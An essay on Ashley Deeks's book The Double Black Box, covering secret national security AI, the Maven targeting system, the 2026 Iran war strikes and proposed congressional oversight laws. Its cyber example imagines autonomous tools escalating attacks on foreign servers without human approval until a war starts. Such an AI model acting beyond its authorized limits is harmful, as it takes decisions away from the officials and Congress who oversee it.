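# Ashley Deeks's "double black box": secret national security AI and democratic accountability

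## What the double black box is and where the idea came from

Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for the use of AI that few people can explain in government decisions that are themselves secret. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) argues that this weakens democratic control over some of the gravest choices the United States makes, including whether to go to war. Congress, the courts and the government's own lawyers already struggle to check what the executive branch does in secret, and she thinks AI will make this harder, even for the officials who make the decisions.

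Deeks teaches law at the University of Virginia and has also seen these decisions made from inside the government. According to the Miller Center's page on *The Double Black Box*, she worked for ten years in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, including a period as legal adviser at the US embassy in Baghdad while Iraqis negotiated their constitution. In 2021 and 2022 she was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. One line of her academic work examined what AI would do for armies and intelligence agencies, and another examined how a democracy can live with government secrecy. While writing the book, she told University of Virginia School of Law alumni in a webinar that she had come to see how much the two overlapped.

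### The two boxes

The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions, most of which comes from classification. Deeks (2020) points out in *Secrecy Surrogates* that the president controls the officials who collect diplomatic, military and intelligence information and sets the rules for classifying it. There are good reasons for much of this secrecy, since a government that wants to hide its tools and sources from an adversary has to hide them from its own public too. The public learned an unusual amount after US forces went after the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, according to the University of Virginia School of Law.

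Insiders also see only part of it, except for a few senior people who can see nearly everything. Under the "need to know" rule, a clearance gives access to the material that a particular job requires. In the Lawfare podcast episode *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks gave the example of a Justice Department lawyer on a case about nuclear secrets, who gets clearance for those secrets but learns nothing about a counterterrorism operation elsewhere. Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, is a law professor who has since joined the AI company Anthropic. He recalled that when he was a national security lawyer, he had no idea what was going on two feet in front of him.

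An official can't object to a program without knowing that it exists. Deeks draws on the legal scholar David Pozen, who calls a secret "deep" when a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that nobody else knows to ask about it. The secret becomes shallower as more people, and more kinds of people, learn of it, even if it stays classified. Like Pozen, Deeks prefers shallow secrets wherever possible.

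The inner box is technical. Conventional software follows rules that one programmer wrote and another can read, such as "if a traveler's name matches an entry on this list, raise an alert." A neural network, the kind of system behind most modern AI, contains no such rule. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the answer on. Developers set the weights indirectly, by repeatedly feeding in examples, measuring how far the output is from the right answer and shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

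In the webinar, Deeks used lung scans as an example. Developers show a system 1,000 labeled images, 500 with cancer and 500 without, then test it on 200 new ones. She said such systems now outperform doctors, although people can't always tell which features of the image they rely on.

Anyone with access to the network can read every weight, but what the system has learned about tumors is spread across many weights, each of which also contributes to other judgments. Rozenshtein made the same point with a military example, saying that no single artificial neuron activates when the system classifies a figure in drone footage as a terrorist. A complete and exact account of one output would be an enormous list of multiplications and additions, which would not explain why the system produced it.

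Researchers in a field called interpretability, or explainable AI, are trying to make AI systems easier to understand, and Rozenshtein asked how much of the book's argument depends on their failing. Deeks called the research important but thought most of her concerns would remain even if it partly succeeded. She said she is not a computer scientist, but understands that making a system more explainable tends to make it less effective. She also said a system can give an explanation that sounds sensible but is made up. Rozenshtein replied that people do this all the time, often without knowing it. That is true, so the fair comparison is with an official under questioning, whose reasons may also be made up.

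Because one box sits inside the other, a person with every clearance needed to get through the outer box may still find no explanation inside. An official with the right authority can declassify a document or clear another person to read it, but that authority can't reveal a neural network's reasons. In *The Double Black Box*, an essay for the national security law site Just Security, Deeks notes that the Pentagon already uses AI to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity. An analyst allowed to watch all of that footage may still not learn why the software marked one truck and passed over another.

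### The four public law values

Deeks judges government by four standards, which she calls public law values: legality, competence, accountability and the duty to justify decisions. They build on *Secrecy Surrogates*, in which she identified four misuses of secrecy: officials hide bad or self-serving policies, hide incompetence, hide lawbreaking, or avoid having to defend a policy in public. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal illegality or error, and Deeks takes the ban as a sign that they have done so.

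Legality means that the government keeps to the Constitution, statutes and international law. The Reagan administration failed that standard in the Iran-Contra affair, when officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money from the sales to Nicaraguan rebels. Competence means doing the job well. In 2006 the US military used an algorithm to predict where insurgents in Iraq were placing roadside bombs. It could test competence by comparing whether patrols that followed the forecasts found more bombs than patrols that did not.

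Accountability requires that an identifiable person answer for the result. If a system wrongly marks a man for detention, the fault might lie with the commander who acted on the output or with the contractor who built the software, and the public needs some way to find out which. The duty to justify means giving reasons to someone who can challenge them. Deeks gives the example of a Treasury secretary testifying before Congress, whose members can keep asking questions until the answers make sense. She suspects that this would be harder with an AI system as the witness. Deeks had already written about justification in *Secret Reason-Giving*, where she observed that public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuse, and asked what happens when the government cannot reveal its reasons.

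Secrecy can cause mistakes as well as hide them, because fewer people can ask awkward questions before a decision is made. In the Just Security essay, Deeks assumes that officials have the same biases as everyone else and work in conditions that make those biases worse. She says she is not accusing them of ill intent.

Deeks's list has changed over time. In 2020 it also included transparency and due process or fairness, and fairness was still on it in the webinar. Transparency is an awkward standard for Deeks, who accepts that much must stay secret. Fairness is the bigger loss because it most directly concerns the people a decision affects, such as detainees or travelers on a no-fly list. The remaining four mostly describe what a government owes its own public.

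All four are about how government decides, and Rozenshtein asked why she had left out what it should decide. Her practical answer was that in a polarized country, people who disagree about what government should do may still agree on how it should do it. Left and right will disagree about whether to use facial recognition on an armed group abroad that some call terrorists and others freedom fighters, or whether to use AI to interfere in a foreign election. They are more likely to agree that government action should be lawful, efficient and accountable. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarizes a 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in which she was still making this case.

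The choice has drawbacks. A careful procedure can approve a tool that should not exist. People may also agree less than they seem to, since everyone wants the government to obey the law, but disputes over secret programs are often about what the law permits. Deeks's examples of legally questionable programs that secrecy helped to preserve include the harsh interrogation of al Qaeda members after 2001. Her proposals also go beyond procedure. They include a flat prohibition on AI in nuclear command and control, according to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book by Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

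### From a warning to a book

Deeks introduced the phrase "double black box" in *Predicting Enemies* (2018). The article begins with American courts and police, who were already using algorithms to decide who should get bail and where to send patrols. Chicago's police had a ranked list of about 1,400 people whom an algorithm rated as likely to shoot someone or be shot. In Wisconsin, a judge gave a man named Loomis a long sentence partly because a program called COMPAS had rated him high risk, and the state would not let him see how the program worked.

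Deeks expected the military to want tools similar to the police algorithms. US forces had detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq, and someone had to keep deciding who was too dangerous to release. She had found no evidence that the military was studying the police algorithms, though she thought it might already have its own. The algorithms she had in mind would make recommendations and officers would decide, so the article was not about autonomous weapons. She advised the government to avoid placing an "algorithmic black box" inside what many people saw as the military's "operational black box".

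Deeks's remedy at that stage was "strategic transparency", meaning that the military should explain when and why it uses such algorithms, how they comply with international law, and how it tests its data. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor who had worked with Deeks at the State Department, reviewed the article for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship. She noted that military use is riskier than police use partly because an army has little data about the local population early in a conflict, and an algorithm trained for one war may not work in the next. She thought strategic transparency was achievable but probably insufficient.

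It also depended on the military's willingness to talk. *Secrecy Surrogates*, published two years later, looked for other sources of pressure. A secrecy surrogate is an actor who can see some secret activity and check the executive on behalf of a public that cannot see it. The term does not imply a contract or legal duty. The familiar surrogates are congressional committees, federal courts, whistleblowers, and leakers. Deeks added technology companies, foreign allies, and states and localities, which became the "nontraditional checks" in the book.

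Deeks argues that the new surrogates can check the executive because it needs their help. A company runs the network that foreign hackers are attacking, an ally has its own intelligence about a shared threat, and a state controls its election machinery. To get their help, federal officials have to share some of what they know and persuade them that it is sound. The surrogates can then object privately, while a leaker has to make information public. The check lasts only as long as the executive needs their cooperation, and Deeks called her conclusions tentative because unclassified evidence of how well the check works is hard to get.

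Deeks had meanwhile written about the inner box in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, where she argued that judges should demand explanations when algorithms are involved in their cases.

In 2018 the double black box was something the government should avoid creating. By her 2024 Just Security essay, Deeks wrote that national security AI had "already arrived". She also expanded the outer box from military operations to the whole national security apparatus, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. She still welcomed candor from the military, but now placed the main burden on the surrogates, old and new.

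Deeks's book, *The Double Black Box*, followed from Oxford University Press in May 2025. Its first part has a chapter on each box and a third on the two together. The second part covers the traditional checks in the US system, then the nontraditional ones, and then the hurdles to international regulation. Patel observes that others had already seen how secrecy and opaque AI would complicate oversight. She credits Deeks with detailing how this happens in practice, down to the government lawyer who cannot trace the data that a contractor used to train a system.

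### Scope, and a bet about general AI

The book is mostly about the United States, though Deeks expects the problem to look much the same in other democracies. It covers intelligence analysis, counterintelligence and homeland security as well as autonomous weapons, which she thinks already take up too much of the discussion. She uses the term high-risk national security AI primarily for tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. She also includes some cyber tools that do neither directly but could start a conflict, much as automated trading can cause a sudden market crash. Her case study is autonomous cyber operations, partly because she expected full autonomy to appear there first and partly because they show how quickly Congress could lose its say over the use of force.

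Deeks's argument assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match a capable person at almost any mental task, was not imminent. In the webinar she said that she did not expect it within a decade, if ever, and that if it came, "all bets are off". She told Rozenshtein that in a world of narrow AI she saw a rough equilibrium between the pressure to keep government lawful and the pressure to keep up with rivals, and that an adversary with AGI could upset it.

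Rozenshtein thought the odds of AGI within a few years were about even, and said even some skeptics expected something close to it within ten years. Deeks replied that AGI would magnify the problem. The public might soon notice that a government had such a system, which would open the outer box a little. But people would not know what the system could do, and the inner box would become more opaque. Agencies that controlled the technology would gain power over those that did not. She acknowledged that there might be consequences she hadn't thought through. Rozenshtein thought the analysis became more relevant as AGI got closer.

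Her reply defends her account of the problem better than it defends the solutions she proposes. She imagines wars in which humans do very little of the strategy or tactics, and a rule about which official must approve a decision matters less when officials make few of the decisions.

By September 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) was describing advanced AI as having moved from commercial software to something viewed as a strategic national asset. That change gives governments more reason to use the most general systems and to keep quiet about them. The assumption has become less plausible, and the book's argument now relies on the answer Deeks gave Rozenshtein.

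## How AI weakens the checks on secret decisions

People who oversee secret programs mostly do so by asking questions. A government lawyer asks what an operation is based on, a committee asks why it went wrong, and a judge asks whether it was legal. Deeks argues that AI will make the answers worse, and that overseers sometimes won't know there is anything to ask about.

### Lawyers, Congress and the courts

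Few secret operations ever reach a court, so the executive's own lawyers often make the final decision on whether one is legal. According to *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from Deeks's book, those lawyers would need to know where an AI tool's training data came from, since the government may have collected some of it without a required warrant or after promising not to collect it. The data's origin is hard to trace when government scientists trained the system, and harder when a contractor did. The lawyers would also need to know which factors the system weighs. Some treaties and statutes assume that a human makes a particular judgment, which raises the question of whether the government may use a machine for it at all.

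Lawyers also have to describe programs to the other branches. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews such surveillance mostly in secret. That case didn't involve AI, but Deeks expects this kind of error to become common once programs use neural networks.

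Deeks thinks engineers gain influence as lawyers lose it. She says engineers embed values in a system when they choose its initial weights and the outcomes it should prioritize. The initial weights of a modern network are usually random, so the choice of outcomes matters much more. For example, a system that searches for missile launchers needs a threshold for how high its confidence score must be before it raises an alert. A lower threshold means fewer missed launchers but more alerts about ordinary trucks. How many trucks to put at risk for each launcher is a question of law and policy, but an engineer can set the threshold without consulting anyone.

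Senior officials may not notice problems with AI tools. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed officials who admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Deeks worries that junior staff will drive the adoption of these tools, and that the few insiders able to judge a tool will fall into groupthink. She expects the Pentagon and the CIA, which have the riskiest tools, to gain power at the expense of State, Treasury and Justice. Rozenshtein didn't find that obvious, since AI could also do much of Treasury's analytical work. Deeks called her prediction a hypothesis for which she had no direct evidence.

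Congress can demand almost any document, but members have to know what to ask for. As Patel summarizes the book, legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had, whether an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths, or whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Members may also not want to know, and software that explained its outputs better would not change that. Rozenshtein suggested that a Congress worried about China would not slow these programs down even if the military accidentally bombed a village, and Deeks conceded that he might well be right.

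Deeks expects little oversight from the courts. Cases about secret operations are rare, partly because people who suspect that a secret program has harmed them usually can't prove it. Judges who get such a case tend to defer to the executive, and few know much about the technology.

Blame is hard to assign even without AI. After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders often can't tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If the strike relied on AI, someone who finds the right agency must still divide the blame among the people who gathered the data, the company that trained the model, the contractor that built it into a larger product and the officer who relied on it. Deeks calls the combined problem "double unaccountability". The Freedom of Information Act does not cover contractors, and the public knows little about what their contracts contain.

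Deeks's own counterexample is Volvo, which accepted responsibility in advance for accidents involving its self-driving cars. It did not have to explain its software to do so. A government could also name a responsible commander before it uses a system, so blame is spread partly because governments allow it.

### The cyber example

Deeks's cyber case study focuses on speed. In the lecture that Handrinos summarizes, she said that the United States and its allies will need to respond to cyberattacks faster than humans can, but that a clash between cyber tools could become a full conflict "almost accidentally".

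Suppose an American tool detects an intruder in a power company's network. Officials have authorized the tool to act without human approval, which would take minutes when the intruder needs only seconds. The tool traces the intrusion to a server abroad, which also helps run a port, and disables it. A foreign defensive tool detects an attack from the United States and disables the American systems that it identifies as the source. The American tool now has a second, larger attack to respond to. Soon both countries have lost services that people depend on. The president has only just heard about the first intrusion when advisers tell him that the country is under attack, and he orders a missile strike.

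The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. That is quick for a conventional crisis but too slow for one that AI escalates within hours. Fighting would already be under way by the time members could vote, so they would be deciding whether to continue it.

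The example works only if officials on both sides have let their tools act outside their own networks without approval. Deeks offers it as a plausible future, and a person still orders the missiles. The escalation also comes mostly from the tools' speed, since two simple programs with fixed rules that anyone could read might escalate in the same way. Opacity matters more afterward, when each government wants to prove that it did not intend the attack but can't explain why its tool picked that server.

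### Whether AI is harder to question than an official

Rozenshtein doubted that machines are worse than people in this respect. A lawyer can train a human targeter extensively, he argued, and still have no idea what that person is thinking. Developers can train an AI system more directly, for instance on data about targeting under the laws of war, and can keep improving it. He compared this to Waymo's self-driving cars, which he said were at least ten times safer than human drivers. If AI targeting also became safer than human targeting, too much caution about it would lead to avoidable deaths.

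Deeks accepted much of this. The US government makes much the same argument against a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and she called it reasonable because a machine doesn't get tired and hasn't just seen a friend die. But she replied that Congress can keep questioning an official, that a system's explanation may be invented, and that law is hard to turn into code.

Questioning works on people because a witness has memories, a paper trail, colleagues who may contradict him and a reason to fear a perjury charge. A neural network has none of these, but investigators can test it in ways they can't test a person. If they have kept the exact version of the model and its inputs, they can rerun the same drone footage thousands of times, changing the truck or the time of day, and see whether the alert disappears. This wouldn't fully explain why the system raised the alert, but it could answer a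 question that a court might care about, such as whether a man's clothing changed the result.

These tests require access to the model, its inputs and its logs, and in national security that access requires a clearance. An investigator with full access may find the model easier to examine than Bob. Members of the public can't run the tests, but they can watch an official testify.

Officials usually approve an AI system's recommendations rather than leaving the decision to it. Congress can still summon an official to explain why a particular truck was targeted, but if the official has come to trust the system too much, the honest answer may be that the software marked it.

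The comparison with Waymo also has a weakness. People notice car crashes and can count them, but they might never find out whether those killed in an airstrike were fighters. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, made this point to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterward, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without those checks, the military can't know whether its tools are improving. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds that the Trump administration has significantly reduced the resources for these checks.

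Deeks's discussion of coding the law relies on an experiment by Lisa Shay of West Point, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues. For their paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, later a chapter of *Robot Law*, they gave 52 programmers real driving data and asked them to write software to detect speeding. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third worked from a detailed specification. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to settle questions that a speed limit leaves open, such as whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether two offenses within a few miles were one violation or two.

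Speed limits are among the clearest laws. The law of armed conflict is less clear. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no sensor measures either. Involving lawyers may not solve the problem. Escher et al. (2022), in *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, asked experts in law and in computer science to build tools that apply a statute, and their preliminary results also showed considerable variation.

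Shay's programmers wrote explicit rules, but Rozenshtein was talking about systems that learn from examples. A developer could train a model on thousands of past strikes that lawyers had labeled lawful or unlawful, without writing a rule about excessive harm. The experiment did not test that approach. The lawyers would face the same kinds of choices when they labeled the strikes, and their choices might be harder to find later because no line of code would record them.

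The experiment also compared programmers with each other, and 52 police officers might have disagreed just as much about who deserved a ticket. Some of that human variation may be worth keeping. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that people judge context better than automated systems do, and that inefficiency protects the public from perfect enforcement. If they are right, a machine that applied every rule exactly might not follow the law better than Bob.

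Deeks's claim that explainable systems are less effective is too broad. It applies when developers use only models simple enough for a person to read, such as a short list of weighted factors. Such a model may well be worse at finding vehicles in drone footage. But interpretability researchers also study networks that developers have already trained, looking for the internal patterns that go with particular outputs. This takes time and money, but it does not reduce accuracy because it does not change the network's weights. Making sure the resulting explanation is true and complete is harder. Deeks's warning about made-up explanations applies here, and it is a better argument than her claim about effectiveness.

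### Maven and the Iran war

These arguments can be partly checked against real operations using the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and the data company Palantir builds it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a platform that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Computer vision models put a yellow box around possible targets, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, and the user can order it and watch the result on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

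The public learned about much of this late. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, draws on *Project Maven*, a book that the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson published in March 2026. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi writes that during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat. Although the raid was widely publicized, Maven's role in it became public only with Manson's book.

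News about the Iran war became public sooner. The war began on February 28, 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). That is ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked how Maven had performed.

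An official account of AI's part in the strikes came from an NAACP lawsuit over air pollution from gas turbines that power data centers for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Justice Department wanted the case dismissed. As Terrill (2026) reports in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data center lawsuit*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the court in June that xAI's Grok had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in the first four days. He said Grok runs inside Maven but did not explain what it had contributed. CSIS names Anthropic's Claude as the model behind Maven's language features. Outsiders can't tell which company's model, if either, influenced a particular strike. That looks like double unaccountability, although the military's logs may well contain the answer.

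A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers may have spent longer on each because several teams can work at once and planners can review targets before a war starts. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time for review. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigor. Neither gives an average review time, which would be the most useful figure.

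On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and that media reports attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Just Security says that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and that, according to recent reporting, commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. An outdated entry in an ordinary database could cause the same disaster without AI. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

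Secrecy hides most of what the public doesn't know about these cases. Officials know, or could find out, how many strikes Maven has aided. They know what a second Pentagon review concluded about the attack on Barakat, and what the Minab investigators have found so far. They could publish all of this without understanding how neural networks work. The algorithmic black box hides less, mainly why the software marked Barakat's vehicle. A commander decided to attack the vehicle, and investigators can ask him about that decision.

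Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the technology works. Shabibi compared strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived, using records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the standard that strikes there had to meet. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the policy.

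None of this shows that Congress was uninformed. Committees receive classified briefings that members can't discuss in public, so they could have known about Maven's role in the 2019 raid before readers of Manson's book did. Maven itself is hardly a deep secret in Pozen's sense, since more than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

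### What would settle the dispute

The military could test Rozenshtein's claim by giving the same past cases, whose outcomes it has already established, to teams with and without AI and counting how often each team mistook a civilian for a target. In an early test of a simpler task, according to Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but the gains it reports are mostly in speed and staffing.

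Deeks claims that the algorithmic black box weakens oversight even for people who can see everything else. Testing this would require investigators with every clearance. They could take a set of mistaken strikes, some involving AI and some not, and try to establish why each one happened and who was responsible. If they failed more often when AI was involved, Deeks would be right. If they succeeded about as often in both groups, secrecy would be the main obstacle and AI would add little to it. For congressional oversight, the useful evidence would be dated records of what officials told the committees about Maven before 2026 and what members asked.

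The Minab investigation could be the first case. Its findings should show whether an old database entry, a model's output or an officer's mistake made the school a target, or whether investigators could not tell.

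## What Congress, the executive and the courts could do

Deeks's main proposal is to specify in law who must approve the riskiest uses of AI and whom they must tell. This would apply earlier than an investigation like the one into the Minab strike, which begins after people have died. She doesn't think any one reform will be enough, and most of her other ideas also adapt existing laws and government offices.

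### A law modeled on covert action

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute, a law that specifies who must approve, review and report a class of executive actions without deciding each case. Her model is the law on covert action, operations abroad in which the United States hides its role. Congress worried that officials could start such an operation without the president's knowledge and draw the country into a conflict, so the president must now sign a written "finding" that the operation supports a specific foreign policy aim and is important to national security. The president normally notifies the intelligence committees before the operation starts, but can limit the notice to a few congressional leaders or, in exceptional cases, delay it.

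Deeks told Rozenshtein that Congress could treat high-risk national security AI in much the same way. Several agencies and their lawyers would examine a proposed use and send the president a recommendation. The president would personally approve or reject the use, and have to notify Congress of each approval and keep it informed. This would partly solve the blame problem, since a president who had signed could not later say that a contractor or a junior officer had made the choice. It would also give the State and Justice Departments a say over tools the Pentagon or the CIA controls.

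Congress would learn of the decision but would not vote on it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, has proposed a stronger rule requiring Congress to approve the decision in advance. That would make members share responsibility for the result, but it would be much slower.

In her Just Security essay, Deeks argues that Congress should at least require reports if it can't agree on a framework statute. She points to existing reports on offensive cyber operations, annual reports on foreign intelligence surveillance, and notices about changes to the legal framework for using force. The War Powers Resolution requires an initial notice within 48 hours and then a report every six months. A report filed after an operation gives a committee a date, a place and an official to ask about, though it comes too late to prevent the operation.

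She also suggests a Joint Committee on AI, with a subcommittee on national security and a permanent staff to act as an in-house think tank. This is her best answer to Patel, who asks whether members of Congress and their staffs could evaluate technical information even if they received it. A permanent staff could build knowledge that a member who sits on several committees can't. But the staff would need security clearances, and the armed services and intelligence committees might not want to share their secrets.

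Rozenshtein doubted that any of this would get past the outer box. Congress can require the president's signature and summon officials to a hearing, he said, but an official who doesn't know why a system chose a target still won't be able to explain the choice. Deeks agreed that oversight probably can't reach the inner box directly, but described two ways it might help indirectly. If committees routinely ask why a system picked one target over another, officials who expect to testify will want systems that produce some explanation. And if officials admit that a system has hit the wrong place, Congress can cut off the system's funding until it reaches a required level of accuracy.

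The threat to funding is the more convincing of the two. An agency that expects questions may choose a system whose explanations satisfy a committee, and Deeks warns that such explanations may be made up. Accuracy is easier to check, because testers can compare a system's answers with the right ones without knowing how it produced them. Congress would still need realistic tests and honest reports of the results.

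### A single deployment and a system in constant use

Patel objects that the covert action and war powers laws were written for separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports commanders on the battlefield may run continuously in the background. Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions or incidents it wanted to hear about.

Suppose that Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, wants to put an autonomous tool into a foreign network that hackers are using to attack American hospitals. The tool would run for 30 days and could disable servers without further human approval. Lawyers from several agencies review the plan and insist that the tool not target a nearby port's computers. The president signs the plan, and the congressional committees receive a notice that names the network, the time limit, the forbidden targets and the commander in charge. That one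 approval covers everything the tool does that month, which may be hundreds of actions. If the tool shuts down the port anyway, Congress knows what the president authorized and whom to question.

For software that recommends targets throughout a war, as Maven does, the effect of the same rules depends on what counts as a use. Suppose the software recommends 300 targets a day. If each recommendation counts as a use, the president has to make a decision about every five minutes, day and night, and Congress receives 600 notices every 48 hours. If the whole system counts as one use, the president signs once and Congress receives one notice. Over the next two years, the contractor could replace the model, the military could take the software to another country, and commanders could start using it to find people as well as vehicles, and nobody would have to tell Congress because the president had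 already approved the system.

The rules would fit better if approvals expired and certain changes required a new approval. Congress could list those changes, such as a new model, a new country, a new type of target, less human review, or an error rate above a set limit. It could also require a report whenever the system contributed to a civilian death. Writing the list would take some of the expertise that Patel doubts Congress has. She also asks whether legislators would need to see a system's data and outputs, or case studies and simulations of how it works. For a system in constant use, simulations would probably be more useful than large volumes of raw output, because staff could compare how the software behaved before and after a change.

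### The Senate bills of 2026

Several senators proposed rules for military AI in 2026, and two of their bills are useful to compare with Deeks's design. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March, according to a summary on congress.wiki. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 in June.

| Proposal | Who approves | What it covers | What Congress learns |
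|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks's framework statute | The president, after agencies and their lawyers make recommendations | High-risk national security AI | Each approval, with continuing updates |
| Gillibrand's bill | A senior Pentagon official, at least at the level of under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Pentagon AI used in lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside its own networks, autonomous weapons and analysis of people in the United States | The first deployment of each category, 15 days ahead or, in extraordinary circumstances, up to 48 hours afterward; a yearly briefing |
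| Slotkin's bill | The defense secretary personally, for waivers only | Pentagon use of AI for nuclear launch, domestic monitoring and autonomous lethal force | Waivers and major changes, under a five-day notice rule |

Both bills apply only to the Pentagon, so neither would cover the CIA or the Department of Homeland Security. Within the Pentagon, Gillibrand's bill covers much more, including software that only recommends targets. Before approving a system, the official would have to make sure the department had tested it, reviewed its legality, recorded its known failures and set up logs good enough for an investigation. Each system would also need an identified person, or chain of people, accountable for decisions made with it. Those people would be entitled to the information needed to understand important outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". Congress can't remove that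 limit by law when nobody knows how to explain an output.

Gillibrand's notice rule has the same weakness as the targeting example. It applies to the "initial operational deployment" of a category, and AI support for lethal targeting falls under a single category. The military was already using such software when she introduced the bill, so Congress might never receive notice for that category. The yearly briefing would help, and so would a rule on reporting incidents. Companies that supply the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or corrupted training data, and seven days to report serious security flaws or alarming behavior by a model. The defense secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. But the rule mostly covers security incidents and doesn't cover civilian deaths.

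Gillibrand goes beyond Deeks on autonomous weapons. She would ban most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, with exceptions such as supervised systems that protect a ship or a base from incoming attacks. For any other such weapon, Congress would first have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. Permission would expire after three years. A bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed takes a middle course. According to Just Security, it would exempt some weapons from review if the defense secretary found them safer and more reliable than the alternatives, a person supervised them continuously, and Congress did not object after hearing of the plan.

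Slotkin's proposal relies on three bans. The defense secretary could waive only the ban on autonomous lethal force, for up to a year at a time, and would have to show that the system made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. Congress would set an accuracy standard, much as Deeks imagined, without having to understand the system. According to the congress.wiki summary, the comparison is hard to validate, and a risky system could pass if the human error rate were high or poorly defined.

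These ideas are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its AI provisions largely follow the Coons and Reed bill. They would write into law the review that the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons already requires, which leaves approval inside the Pentagon. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that systems work in realistic conditions. Any accuracy standard depends on having staff to measure accuracy, but the Pentagon's budget request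 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee also adopted Slotkin's three bans and dropped her waiver, according to Just Security. The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch or detonate a weapon. Gillibrand would also keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets. Deeks's proposed ban on AI in nuclear command and control could be broader still, covering software that warns of an incoming attack.

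The House passed its own version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Just Security describes the House bill's AI safeguards as less prescriptive. One provision would have the Pentagon update the autonomous weapons directive and extend it to AI that materially influences decisions to use force, which would include targeting software.

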